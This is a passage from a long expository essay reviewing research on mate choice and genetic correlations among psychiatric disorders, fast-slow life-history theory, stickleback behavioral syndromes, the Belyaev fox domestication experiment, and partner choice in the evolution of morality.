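Mate choice alone could account for the genetic correlation between alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia. Combined with some misdiagnosis, it could also account for the one between ADHD and depression. The genetic correlations between anxiety and depression, and between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, are far too high to be explained this way.

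Border and colleagues also looked for traces of past mate choice in the genome. Children inherit different chromosomes independently, so if people mated at random, the variants on a person's odd-numbered chromosomes would not predict those on the even-numbered ones. This holds even if many genes affect more than one trait, because each gene sits on a single chromosome. They calculated a polygenic score for one trait from the odd chromosomes and a score for another trait from the even chromosomes. The scores did correlate. The strength of the correlation varied between pairs of traits, and partner correlations explained 48% of that variation.

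Such correlations can also arise in other ways, for instance when families from different regions differ in many unrelated variants at once. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* cautions that it is often unclear whether genetic signs of assortative mating come from mate choice or from something more general. In the British data, though, mate choice is the more likely source, because the correlations between odd and even chromosomes did not help to predict genetic correlations once the researchers accounted for partner correlations.

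### How realistic is the mating model?

In *Potential bias in genetic correlations*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Grotzinger and Keller (2022) accept that mating patterns across two traits can inflate estimates of genetic overlap. The estimated size of the effect depends on how realistic the mating model is. Border and colleagues assumed that people choose partners for the traits themselves, that partner correlations stay constant across generations, and that parents affect these traits in their children only through genes. They acknowledge that each assumption is probably wrong for some pairs of traits.

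Partner correlations seem fairly stable. Fan, Dehkordi and colleagues (2024), in *Assortative mating across nine psychiatric disorders is consistent and persistent over cultures*, found similar patterns in Taiwan, Denmark and Sweden. In Taiwan, where they compared people born from the 1930s to the 1990s, the correlation changed clearly over time for only 16 of 81 combinations of disorders, and it became stronger for 15 of those. But their data included diagnoses made after partners had met, so some of the correlation may come from partners becoming more alike over time, which cannot affect the genes they pass on.

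Two studies avoid most of this problem by using only early diagnoses. In *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, Torvik, Sunde and colleagues (2024) examined the medical records of all 93,963 couples in Norway who had their first child between 2016 and 2020. In records from five to ten years before the birth, the typical correlation between partners was 0.14 for the same mental health condition and 0.13 for different ones. With a heritability of 0.5, a cross-partner correlation of 0.13 would eventually produce a genetic correlation of about 0.065, which LD score regression would estimate as 0.13. That is less than half the average of 0.29 in the earlier study of 11 disorders.

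*Assortative Mating Across the Full Spectrum of Mental Disorders* (Golovina, Gutvilig and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.27 million Finnish partnerships, counting only diagnoses made before the couple moved in together or married. Personality disorders in women correlated at 0.35 with substance use disorders in their male partners. But only 39% of the couples had children, and the correlation was weaker among those who did. Couples without children don't contribute to genetic correlations in the next generation, so figures for all couples probably overstate the genetic effect.

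The assumption that people choose partners for the traits themselves looks doubtful. If they did, the correlation between a person and their partner's sibling would be the partner correlation times the sibling correlation. For example, a partner correlation of 0.14 and a sibling correlation of 0.20 would give 0.028. Torvik and colleagues found that in-laws were more alike than this rule predicts for 20 of 22 traits, although the difference was statistically clear for only nine. Matching on something related to the traits would explain the excess. Education accounts for part of this matching, since adjusting for education or school grades reduced the partner correlations in health by 30% to 40%.

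This could make the simulations wrong in either direction. Partners who met in a neighborhood that encourages drinking may drink alike without having similar genes. But if people match on a general lack of restraint that diagnoses measure poorly, their genes may be more alike than their diagnoses suggest.

### Comparing children with their own parents

Family studies can avoid the need for a mating model. A parent with two different versions of a variant passes on one of them at random. If researchers know both parents' genes, they can test whether children who inherited one version differ from children who could have inherited it but did not. Parents pass on each chromosome independently, so a child who inherits a variant linked to drinking on one chromosome is no more likely to inherit a variant linked to impulsiveness on another. Mate choice therefore has almost no effect on genetic correlations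 estimated this way.

*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) estimated genetic correlations within families using data from 16 studies of people of European ancestry. Where parents' genetic data were missing, they were inferred from other relatives' data. For 22 pairs of traits, the within-family correlation differed clearly from the usual estimate. The correlation between education and body mass index, for example, was −0.07 within families, compared with the usual estimate of −0.29. For many other pairs, the two estimates were nearly the same.

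Partner correlations explained 41% of the variation in the usual genetic correlations, but only 15% of the variation in those estimated within families. This supports the argument that mate choice inflates the usual estimates. But partner correlations explained less than 7% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of estimate, so other influences probably contribute, possibly including the home that parents provide. If educated parents pass on variants associated with education and also serve healthier food, those variants will seem to reduce weight in an ordinary study but not in a comparison within families.

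*Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes for some traits of Norwegian children. Controlling for the parents' genes reduced the genetic correlation between depressive symptoms at age eight and depression in other studies from 0.40 to 0.15, and the correlation with smoking from 0.24 to 0.08. The correlation with education did not shrink, going from −0.20 to −0.26. These figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.1. The correction is also only partial, because only the children's traits were studied within families, while the results for depression, smoking and education came from ordinary studies, with whatever distortion those contain.

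The overall pattern of psychiatric risk seems less affected by how people choose partners. In *The structure of psychiatric comorbidity without selection and assortative mating*, Ayorech, Torvik and colleagues (2024) calculated polygenic scores for 11 disorders and related traits in 25,293 Norwegian families. They then subtracted the scores expected for each child from the parents' scores, which left only the differences due to chance in which genes the child inherited. The same factors, including a general factor dominated by depression, anxiety and neuroticism, fit the scores before and after the subtraction.

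This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights in the scores came from ordinary genome studies. Suppose mate choice has made a variant that affects drinking look as if it also affects depression. The variant will then count toward both scores, so a child who inherits it by chance will score higher on both. The two scores will therefore correlate within families even if the variant has no effect on depression.

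Ayorech and colleagues also compared the parents with each other. For single disorders, the mother's and father's scores correlated at about 0.02 for schizophrenia and 0.01 or less for almost everything else. Partners could still match genetically, because the scores are poor measures of a person's genes. If a score correlates at 0.3 with the true genetic value, a true partner correlation of 0.1 will appear as 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009. After correcting for this with a statistical model, the researchers found no matching on the general factor, but partners correlated at 0.26 on a factor that contrasts risk for anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder with risk for alcohol problems. That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.44, but matching on restraint could strengthen an externalizing cluster.

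Nobody has separated the effects of shared biology and partner choice for externalizing as a whole. Tan and colleagues had to drop alcohol use disorder and cannabis use because they had data on too few people. The externalizing factor from genome studies is based on ordinary genetic correlations, so any inflation in them carries over into the factor. The twin results suggest that much of the cluster has a basis in shared biology, but part of what genome studies measure may reflect only the choice of partners.

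## Fast and slow life strategies as an explanation of trait clusters

Shared genes and the choice of partners can explain how impulsiveness, early sex and risk taking come to occur together, but not why these particular traits cluster. Some psychologists think natural selection favored the combination because the traits work well together. The idea comes from life-history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide time and energy among growth, survival, mating and parenting.

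An animal can use each unit of energy only once. A mouse that puts most of its food into a large litter has less left to keep itself alive, and each pup gets less milk. An organism's life-history strategy is the way it settles such trade-offs. Rabbits mature quickly, have many young, give each one little care and die early. Elephants mature slowly, raise a few calves with great care and live for decades. Most mammals fall between these extremes on what biologists call the fast-slow continuum.

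*Rethinking the Fast-Slow Continuum of Individual Differences* (Del Giudice, 2020) reports that the continuum typically accounts for 70% to 80% of the variation between mammal species in life-history traits, or 30% to 50% after removing the effects of body size. A second axis separates animals such as gazelles, which are born large and well developed after a long pregnancy, from animals such as kangaroos, which are born tiny and depend on their mothers for longer. *Life histories are not just fast or slow*, a review by biologists, concludes that a single continuum cannot fully account for the differences between species.

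In 1970 the ecologist Eric Pianka proposed that unstable environments produce fast species, while stable and crowded ones produce slow species. He called the slow ones "K-selected", after the symbol for the largest population an environment can support. Nettle and Frankenhuis (2020), in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, report that Pianka drew up his list of fast and slow traits for an undergraduate class, without a formal model. Selection experiments did not support the predictions, and most biologists moved on to models of how death rates at different ages affect evolution, but the letter K remained in use in psychology.

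### The fast person and the slow person

The psychologist Aurelio José Figueredo and his colleagues apply the continuum to individual people. In their account, a "fast" person matures and has sex early, has many partners, takes risks, acts on impulse, exploits others and invests little in children or relatives. These traits would suit someone who may not live long and so gains little from saving, patient courtship or a good reputation. A "slow" person plans ahead, stays with one partner and helps family and friends.

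This account covers much of the externalizing cluster. In 1989, David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers proposed that a single, partly heritable disposition underlies teenage promiscuity and 25 kinds of delinquent act, from drug abuse to vandalism. One of their two explanations was that this disposition reflects a reproductive strategy.

Proponents disagree about what makes a person fast or slow. Figueredo's group emphasizes genes that coordinate many traits. Jay Belsky, Laurence Steinberg and Patricia Draper argued in 1991 that children use their first five to seven years as a sign of what adult life will be like, so that those with unstable families and unpredictable resources develop a faster strategy.

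### Measuring the strategy with questionnaires

In *The K-factor* (2005), Figueredo, Vásquez and colleagues gave university students questionnaires on their fathers' care, their attachment to romantic partners, their efforts to find mates, their willingness to manipulate others and their risk taking. A single factor linked the answers. *The K-Factor, Covitality, and Personality* (2007) reported a larger test, using data from 2,095 American parents aged 25 to 74 who had taken part in a national survey. Figueredo and colleagues used 181 of the survey's questions to build 20 scales that they expected to reflect a slow strategy. All 20 loaded positively on one factor. The table gives about half of the loadings.

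| Scale | Loading on the K-factor |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.63 |
| Persistence | 0.62 |
| Altruism toward non-relatives | 0.61 |
| Making the best of bad situations | 0.61 |
| Support from friends | 0.48 |
| Financial status | 0.43 |
| Relationship with mother | 0.40 |
| Quality of marriage | 0.37 |
| Religiosity | 0.27 |
| Seeking advice | 0.24 |

The researchers report that the factor explained 70% of the "reliable variance", which seems to mean the variation that the scales share with one another. Averaging the squares of the 20 loadings shows that it explained only about 21% of all the variation in the scales. The loadings hardly changed when the researchers removed the differences associated with sex, race, income and education, so social class does not explain the factor.

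But these scales are doubtful measures of life history. None of them records age at first sex, number of partners or age at first birth. High scorers say that they plan, persist, have supportive friends and get on with their families, but nobody checked whether they also reproduce later. People who describe themselves favorably on every scale would produce a similar factor, although the earlier student study checked for this bias and found that it did not explain the results.

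Some of the reasoning is also circular. Neurotic people worry and avoid risks, so we might expect neuroticism to be a slow trait. But in questionnaire data it correlates with supposedly fast traits, so researchers have counted it as fast and then treated the correlation as support for the theory. Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, object that a theory used like this is almost impossible to refute. Del Giudice, who defends the fast-slow approach, agrees on this point.

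The results of later studies fit a single fast-slow continuum poorly. *On the Psychometric Study of Human Life History Strategies* found evidence of two independent dimensions. *The structure and invariance of human life history indicators* (2020) found only a small inverse correlation between competing for mates and "Super-K", a broader factor that combines the K-factor with health and personality. If people varied along a single continuum, those who compete hardest for mates should score clearly lower on Super-K.

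### Does danger favor a fast strategy?

Nettle and Frankenhuis point out that a high risk of dying soon does not favor early breeding if the danger kills at random, contrary to the usual argument. Suppose some animals breed once, at age one, and leave 1.2 young each, while others breed once, at age two, and leave 1.69. The early breeders multiply by 1.2 a year and the late breeders by 1.3, because 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. If a danger then kills the same fraction of animals each year at every age, both rates fall by that fraction, and the late breeders still multiply faster.

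Now suppose a disease kills a random half of all the animals every year. Half of the early breeders live long enough to breed, so their numbers are multiplied by 0.6 each year. Only a quarter of the late breeders live that long, so their numbers are multiplied by about 0.42 every two years, or 0.65 a year. The late breeders still do better, by the same ratio as before. A larger share of them die before breeding, but the early breeders go through two generations of losses in the same two years.

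Random deaths can still matter through crowding. If a smaller population leaves more food for newborns, newborn survival rises until the population stops shrinking. Suppose this multiplies the number of surviving young of both types by 1.67. An early breeder now leaves 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 offspring, while a late breeder leaves only 0.42 × 1.67 = 0.70, so early breeding wins. The intuitive argument therefore works only for some populations.

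The effect of mortality on life strategy also depends on who dies and what kills them. Nettle and Frankenhuis note that dangers that mainly kill the young strengthen selection for survival late in life, which should lead a species to evolve a slower strategy. Del Giudice cites a model of how individuals should respond to their own surroundings, in which high juvenile mortality favors maturing early but a shortage of food favors maturing late. A poor and violent neighborhood could therefore push a child toward both early and late maturation.

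In a 2015 model by Baldini, harsh environments often favor slower life strategies. Del Giudice objects that animals in this model can avoid death by investing in survival, whereas the usual argument concerns deaths they can't prevent. This criticism is fair, but Zietsch and Sidari reasonably doubt that many real deaths are unavoidable.

### Do children adjust to harsh homes?

Even if danger makes a population evolve a faster life strategy, a child who grows up in danger won't necessarily develop one. Adjusting early helps only if conditions in childhood predict conditions decades later, and researchers know little about how well they did so for our ancestors. Del Giudice mentions another possibility, that early stress damages the body and so predicts the child's own lifespan, even if the surroundings change.

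Twin studies are a bigger problem for this version of the theory. In *The Heritability of Life History Strategy*, Figueredo and colleagues measured the K-factor in 642 pairs of twins from the same national survey. It correlated at 0.60 in identical pairs and 0.27 in fraternal pairs, which gives a heritability of about 0.65 and no effect of the shared home. Twins raised in a harsh or unpredictable home mostly share that experience, which should have made both identical and fraternal pairs more alike. Studies of age at first birth and number of sexual partners also find little effect of the shared home.

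Girls who grow up without their fathers tend to reach puberty earlier, as the theory predicts. But fathers who leave may also pass on genes for early puberty. Zietsch and Sidari report that links between childhood conditions and adult traits often weaken or disappear when researchers control for genes.

Del Giudice calls this conflict a major challenge. He suggests it may arise partly because some children are genetically more sensitive to their surroundings than others. Identical twins would then respond to a harsh home in the same way and fraternal twins in different ways, and the difference would appear genetic in a twin study. He also cites research in which children matured faster after disasters such as earthquakes. Severe trauma may therefore speed up maturation, but it is unclear whether the milder stresses that vary between ordinary families also do.

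### From differences between species to differences between people

The biologist Stephen Stearns helped document the fast-slow continuum in mammals in the 1980s. In *On the use of “life history theory” in evolutionary psychology* (2020), he and Rodrigues criticize how psychologists use it. They are among several critics who warn that a pattern between species need not hold between individuals.

Zietsch and Sidari explain that because rabbits and elephants do not interbreed, selection can keep an elephant's genes for a large body together with its genes for careful parenting. Within a population, sexual reproduction reshuffles such combinations in every generation. In Zietsch and Sidari's simulations, even intense selection for particular combinations of traits produced only weak correlations, which disappeared as soon as selection stopped. The correlations were weaker when more genes influenced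 the traits.

Variants that affect several traits would survive this reshuffling. Figueredo and colleagues found that the genetic influences on most of their scales were correlated, and took this as evidence for regulatory genes that control the whole strategy. That conclusion goes too far, because a genetic correlation can also arise when one trait causes another, and because thousands of variants with tiny effects influence traits like these. Del Giudice replies that many variants with small effects can act through the same hormones. For example, testosterone affects the balance between mating and parenting in many vertebrates, so variants that alter the body's response to it could shift several traits together.

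This makes a coordinated strategy possible but does not show that people have one. Del Giudice himself calls the step from species to individuals a "gambit", a working assumption that may be wrong in any particular case.

The fast-slow explanation has mostly failed in animals so far. Zietsch and Sidari cite a 2018 meta-analysis in which Royauté and colleagues examined behavioral, physiological and life-history traits that should correlate if individuals of a species differ in pace of life. The average correlation was 0.06 overall and 0.02 in vertebrates. In females it was −0.16, which is in the opposite direction to the prediction. Del Giudice replies that the researchers tested a tentative list of fast and slow traits that was never meant to fit every species.

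He adds that chance keeps such correlations low. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variation in lifespan within a species. A trait that explains a quarter of the remaining variation, measured with 80% reliability, will correlate with lifespan at only √(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.32. But luck can't explain a correlation whose direction is opposite to the predicted one.

### When some people have more of everything

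Differences in resources can hide a trade-off or even reverse it, much as differences in practice made the fast typists also the accurate ones. Suppose each bird in a flock has R units of energy. It spends R/2 + d on its own survival and R/2 − d on eggs, where d measures how strongly it favors survival. If R and d vary independently, then:

covariance of survival and eggs = ¼ × variance of R − variance of d

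If every bird has the same amount of energy, only the last term remains, and the correlation is −1. But if R has a standard deviation of 20 and d has one of 5, the covariance is 100 − 25 = 75, and the correlation is 75/125 = 0.6. Each bird still has to divide its energy between survival and eggs, but birds with more energy tend to put more into both.

People differ in money, health and the number of harmful mutations they carry, so the same thing could happen with human traits. These differences may explain the K-factor better than a slow strategy does. High scorers report more money, more support, better relationships and more self-control, and the K-factor correlates at 0.50 with a factor for physical and mental health. A strategy should have disadvantages as well as benefits, and it is hard to find a disadvantage in these scales. Adjusting for income and education removes only part of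 the difference in people's general condition.

Zietsch and Sidari support this explanation with genetic correlations between measures of physical and mental health, many of them from the UK Biobank. When every trait is scored so that higher means worse, most of the correlations are positive, as we would expect if harmful mutations tend to damage several traits at once.

Del Giudice accepts that condition matters, but notes that these data leave out impulsiveness, risk taking and the timing of reproduction. He argues that researchers can reveal the underlying trade-offs by controlling for condition, and cites a study of wild baboons as an example. He also points out that the genetic influences on schizophrenia and autism have a small positive correlation, but those on schizophrenia are associated with more risk taking and those on autism with less. A single scale from good to bad condition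 would not produce this pattern.

Either of the two explanations could still be right for the externalizing cluster. The genetic factor described earlier includes early sex, many partners and risk taking, which resembles a fast strategy. But it also includes smoking and attention problems, and genes that weaken restraint could produce all of these traits without any strategy. To support the fast-slow account, researchers would have to show that these traits bring reproductive benefits that make up for their harms, at least in the conditions in which people evolved.

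Psychologists continue to build on the theory. Chang and Lu (2025), in *Life History and Child Development*, assume that development responds to the environment. *A psychological model and measurement of the fast-slow life history strategy* (2025) introduces a questionnaire and reports support for its validity from 1,491 people, but acknowledges that psychologists still dispute whether theories about species apply to individuals. A better questionnaire cannot settle that dispute, because parents give their children both genes and a home. Comparing relatives can help separate the two, and so far such comparisons suggest that genes contribute more to the cluster than the shared home does. It is much less certain that natural selection assembled those genetic influences into a strategy.

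## Boldness and aggression in sticklebacks, and tameness in foxes

Biologists can test whether selection builds trait clusters by breeding animals for a single trait or exposing them to predators, which they can't do with people. In people, words and judgments can also create clusters. A boy known as a troublemaker may start to act like one, and a teacher who dislikes him may rate him badly on everything. Sticklebacks and foxes have no language or moral code, so if their traits go together, something else must be the cause.

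A behavioral syndrome is a correlation between different behaviors across the individuals in an animal population. In *Behavioral syndromes*, Sih, Bell and Johnson (2004) also use the term when individuals keep their rank on one behavior across different situations. For example, the salamander larvae that are most active when no predators are around also tend to be the most active when they can smell sunfish. Active larvae grow faster, but sunfish eat more of them.

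A syndrome can make an animal behave in ways that harm it. For example, some female fishing spiders attack every male that approaches and so never mate. One proposed explanation is that scarce food favors ferocious hunters among young females, and the ferocity carries over into adulthood.

### Constraint or adaptation?

In 1976 Felicity Huntingford reported that male sticklebacks that were aggressive toward rivals were also bold toward predators. She suggested that sex hormones affect both behaviors. If so, selection for aggression would make the fish bolder too, even where bold fish are more likely to be eaten. Biologists call this a constraint because the two traits cannot easily evolve separately.

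Breeding experiments show that hormones and behavior are linked. Ruiz Gomez (2009) describes two lines of rainbow trout, one bred for a strong cortisol response to stress and one for a weak response. The lines also came to differ in aggression and willingness to take risks. In great tits, four generations of selection produced a line of quick, bold explorers and a line of slow, shy ones, and the two lines also differed in their hormones.

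The alternative is that selection builds the correlation because some traits work well together. For instance, a bold fish that feeds in the open may need aggression to keep the food it finds, while a shy fish may gain little from fighting. Sih and colleagues explain that comparing populations can distinguish the two explanations. A constraint should produce the same correlation in every population of a species, and populations that are bolder on average should also be more aggressive on average. If selection builds the correlation, it should appear only in populations where the combination is advantageous.

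The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because constraints can evolve too. If a hormone links two behaviors in a harmful way, selection should favor genes that weaken its effect on one of them. In fruit flies, experimenters have even separated the proportions of tiny wing parts that normally vary together. A shared mechanism may therefore slow the separation of two traits without preventing it.

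### Sticklebacks with and without predators

The three-spined stickleback is a good species for this test because it lives in many isolated lakes and ponds, only some of which contain larger fish that eat it. Predators eat roughly 80% of young sticklebacks, according to the University of Illinois' *Can Fish Be Mr. Personality* (2010).

In *Behavioural syndromes differ predictably between 12 populations of three-spined stickleback* (2007), Niels Dingemanse and his colleagues tested young fish from each population on five behaviors: aggression toward other sticklebacks, general activity, and responses to new food, a new environment and an altered one. In large ponds with predatory fish, the more aggressive sticklebacks were also more active and more exploratory. In small ponds without predators, these behaviors were unrelated or weakly related.

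This is hard to explain if the same hormones link the behaviors in all sticklebacks. But the ponds with predators were also larger, and they may have differed in food or crowding, so the comparison alone cannot show that predators were responsible.

Alison Bell and Andrew Sih tested the effect of predators directly in *Exposure to predation generates personality in threespined sticklebacks* (2007). They measured boldness and aggression in fish from a population where the two were unrelated, exposed the fish to trout that could eat them, and measured the survivors again. Boldness and aggression were now correlated, both because the trout ate some kinds of fish more than others and because the surviving fish changed their behavior.

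Each process can create a correlation on its own. Suppose, for example, that a pond contains 100 sticklebacks, 25 with each combination of traits.

| | Before | After selective deaths | After individual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and aggressive | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Bold and peaceful | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Shy and aggressive | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Shy and peaceful | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

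In the middle column, trout eat 15 fish from each of the mixed groups (bold and peaceful, or shy and aggressive) and five from each of the others. Boldness now predicts aggression among the survivors, although no individual fish has changed its behavior. In the last column, the trout eat nothing, but the sight of them makes ten bold and peaceful fish shy, and ten shy and aggressive fish peaceful.

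The two processes affect the next generation differently. If the fish have only reacted to the trout, their young may show no correlation until they meet trout themselves. If the trout removed certain combinations of genes, the young will inherit some of the correlation. But if separate genes influence boldness and aggression, that correlation will soon fade unless the trout keep killing selectively.

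Dingemanse, Van Der Plas and colleagues (2009), in *Individual experience and evolutionary history of predation affect expression of heritable variation*, later reared stickleback families from one population that had lived with predatory fish and one that had not, and exposed only some of the young to a predator. The results suggest that both ancestry and experience influence how much inherited differences show in the fish. *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms* tested more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage. It found that the genetic correlation between how much a fish first explored a new place and how its exploration changed over the next few hours differed between populations of the same species.

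Predators do not always have this effect. In *An experimental test of the effect of predation upon behaviour*, Miller, Samuk and Rennison (2016) split each of five families of hybrid sticklebacks between a pair of large outdoor ponds and added trout to one pond in each pair. After the fish had bred there for two generations, the researchers tested 12 from each pond. Fish with heavier armor around the pelvis swam higher in the water, with a correlation of 0.26, but this correlation was no stronger in the ponds with trout. The fish were hybrids between two species, and interbreeding should have broken up many of the parent species' combinations of traits. The link between armor and swimming depth survived, which suggests that the same genes, or genes close together on a chromosome, influence both. The researchers did not measure aggression, and with only five pairs of ponds they could have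 missed a modest effect of the trout.

Other species also provide exceptions. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* found that poison frog tadpoles that moved more in a new environment also left a shelter sooner, and that this correlation did not differ clearly between tadpoles that had met predators and those that had not. Predators occupy about half of this population's pools, so the syndrome may have evolved long before these tadpoles hatched. That explanation does not work for the wild zebrafish in *Population, sex and body size*. Activity and boldness were related in only two populations, both from places with few predators, and in those populations the more active fish were less inclined to inspect a predator.

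The stickleback results rule out a fixed link between boldness and aggression throughout the species. A hormone could still affect both behaviors, if the strength of its effects depends on a fish's genes and experience. Predators are probably one of the conditions that strengthen the link in sticklebacks, but in animals generally they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the link.

### How strong are behavioral syndromes?

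Most behavioural syndromes are weak. Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg (2012), in *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes*, combined studies of traits such as boldness, exploration and aggression, and found that the correlations between them were positive but small on average.

One reason is that animals vary from day to day. *The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) found that lasting differences between individuals account for about 37% of the variation in a typical behavior. Suppose that fish's usual levels of boldness and aggression correlate at 0.5, and that daily changes in the two are unrelated. If researchers test each fish once on each behavior, they will find a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.37 × 0.37), or about 0.19. Testing both behaviors on the same afternoon can cause the opposite error. Hungry fish may be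 both bolder and more aggressive that day, which produces a correlation even if the fish don't differ in the long run.

In *The contribution of additive genetic variation to personality variation*, Dochtermann, Schwab and Sih (2015) estimated that genes explain about 52% of the lasting differences in behavior between individuals. This figure is for single behaviors and does not give the genetic share of the correlations between them, which is harder to estimate because it requires many animals of known parentage.

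Syndromes also don't fit neatly into the fast and slow life strategies discussed earlier, which imply that bold animals should die young. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020), in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, found that behavior explained 5.8% of the variation in survival, and that in the wild the animals that took more risks lived longer. Perhaps those animals were in better condition, so the risks were less dangerous for them.

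### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the most famous experiment on trait clusters in animals, using silver foxes. He wanted to know why domestic animals of different species tend to share features such as white patches, floppy ears and curly tails, a pattern that Charles Darwin had described and biologists now call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that all of these features followed from selection for tameness. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) recounts the project's history, including how close the authorities came to shutting it down in its first year. Belyaev's student Lyudmila Trut later led the project.

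Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, from Soviet fur farms. In each generation, an experimenter put a hand into each cage and bred only the foxes that reacted best, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. Within ten generations, some foxes whined for attention and wagged their tails when people approached. According to *Being a Dog*, their blood contained far less cortisol than that of unselected foxes.

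Other traits also changed, though some changed in very few animals. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) collects the published frequencies.

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

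The tame foxes also matured about a month earlier, and 16% of them had a longer breeding season.

A popular explanation involves the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that later form pigment cells, parts of the skull and ears, and the part of the adrenal glands that releases adrenaline. If selection for tameness favored genes that weaken the neural crest, it could produce calmer foxes with white patches and floppy ears. The shared origin of these traits would constrain them to change together, much as a hormone is proposed to do in sticklebacks.

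### Were the foxes already half tame?

Lord and colleagues object that popular accounts often treat Belyaev's foxes as wild. The foxes' ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. Leo Frank, a fur promoter, sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. Genetic tests on 24 foxes from the experiment traced all their maternal lines to Canada.

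Several of the supposed side effects of tameness were already present in foxes on the island. Breeders there deliberately selected for white markings because unusual coats were valuable, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears. Belyaev may therefore have only made existing variants more common.

Despite this history, selection for tameness could still have made white patches more common. Lord and colleagues therefore set three conditions. A trait should appear or spread rapidly when selection for tameness begins, be more common in selected animals than in unselected ones, and be most common among the tamest of the selected animals. They found no trait that met all three conditions in the foxes or in any of seven other species.

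The last condition is the most informative. The experiment compared one selected population with one unselected population, and few animals bred in each generation. If an especially tame male happened to have white patches, he could spread them through the selected population even if separate genes affected tameness and white patches. If the same genes affect both traits, descendants with white patches should also tend to be tamer. Nobody has reported this in the foxes, and in rats bred for tameness, white spots and tameness were not inherited together.

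Skull measurements support the same conclusion. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, measured 73 skulls from tame foxes, unselected farm foxes and wild foxes from the farm foxes' region of origin. The wild foxes differed from both farmed groups about three times as much as the farmed groups differed from each other, and had about 7% more room for the brain relative to skull size. Most of the change thus seems to have come from decades of fur farming or from differences between the founders and other wild foxes, and little from Belyaev's selection.

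Defenders of the syndrome have replied. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, judged that the evaluation fell short. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) accepts some of the criticism about the foxes' origins but considers the three conditions too strict, since they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. It defends a smaller core of traits but agrees there is little evidence that the same genes cause them all. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that the evidence for even this core comes from poor comparisons. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses.

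*The domestication of the larynx* notes that the experiment also worked in wild-caught rats, where selection for tameness changed physiology and brain chemistry too. This is good evidence that the effects on behavior and hormones are real, but much weaker evidence that selection for tameness produces floppy ears and white patches. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that pigmentation did not predict cortisol levels, although it might have if a single mechanism controlled both.

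The tame foxes may have had a longer breeding season simply because they were less stressed, since chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals. In an early report from the experiment, less fearful foxes bred earlier, and one that grew more fearful with age no longer did. Fear itself may therefore delay breeding, which would link tameness to the longer season even if no gene directly affects both.

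Selection for tameness probably produced the cluster of calm behavior, low cortisol and early breeding in the foxes, while their unusual coats and ears may be due more to chance and breeding for the fur trade. Traits can therefore cluster in animals that have no words for them. But a cluster need not be typical of the species, since boldness and aggression in sticklebacks can be unrelated until the fish are exposed to predatory trout.

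## Whether evolution made moral character one disposition or many

People use gossip to choose friends, business partners and spouses. Some evolutionary theorists think these choices shaped moral character by favoring people who are reliable in all their dealings. Others think fairness, loyalty, courage and care for relatives solved different problems for our ancestors and evolved as separate systems.

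If people evolved one general disposition to be a good partner, those who are honest about money should also tend to keep promises, share fairly and return favors, and the genetic influences on these traits should largely overlap. If each virtue has its own system, honesty should only weakly predict loyalty or courage, and most genetic influences should affect only one virtue.

### Why a good name pays

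*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) illustrates partner choice with cleaner fish, which eat parasites off the skin of larger fish. A cleaner can cheat by eating its client's mucus instead, but the client may then swim away to another cleaner. The cheat loses a meal when the client leaves, so the client doesn't need to punish it. Cleaners also cheat less when another potential client is nearby.

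People also leave bad partners. Among the Chenchu, a hunter-gatherer people in India, those who quarrel can move to another group, but they usually have only two or three to choose from. A man known to be selfish or violent may find that none of them will keep him for long.

According to Baumard and colleagues, people's choice of partners favors fairness in particular. Suppose one hunter spends three days on a joint hunt and another spends one. The first should get three times as much meat, because otherwise she would do better to take the one-day role in three different hunts. Partners will exploit someone who regularly accepts less than a fair share and leave someone who demands more.

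A selfish person can behave fairly whenever it is to their advantage. Baumard and colleagues imagine a choice between two partners with equally clean records. Bob respects other people's interests only when it benefits him, while Ann does so because she cares about fairness. Ann is the better partner, because Bob will cheat if he is sure of getting away with it. So anyone choosing a partner has good reason to find out why a candidate behaves fairly.

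### Why observers generalize from one act to others

The behavior that matters most to a partner happens when the partner isn't looking, so people have to judge from the few acts they do see. Suppose half the people in a village are like Ann, who cheats 5% of the time when she thinks she is alone, and half are like Bob, who cheats 50% of the time. If a villager sees a newcomer cheat, the probability that the newcomer is like Ann falls from 50% to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If the newcomer has the opportunity to cheat and doesn't, the probability rises only to 0.95/1.45, or 66%. One good act is therefore not enough to restore a reputation damaged by one bad act.

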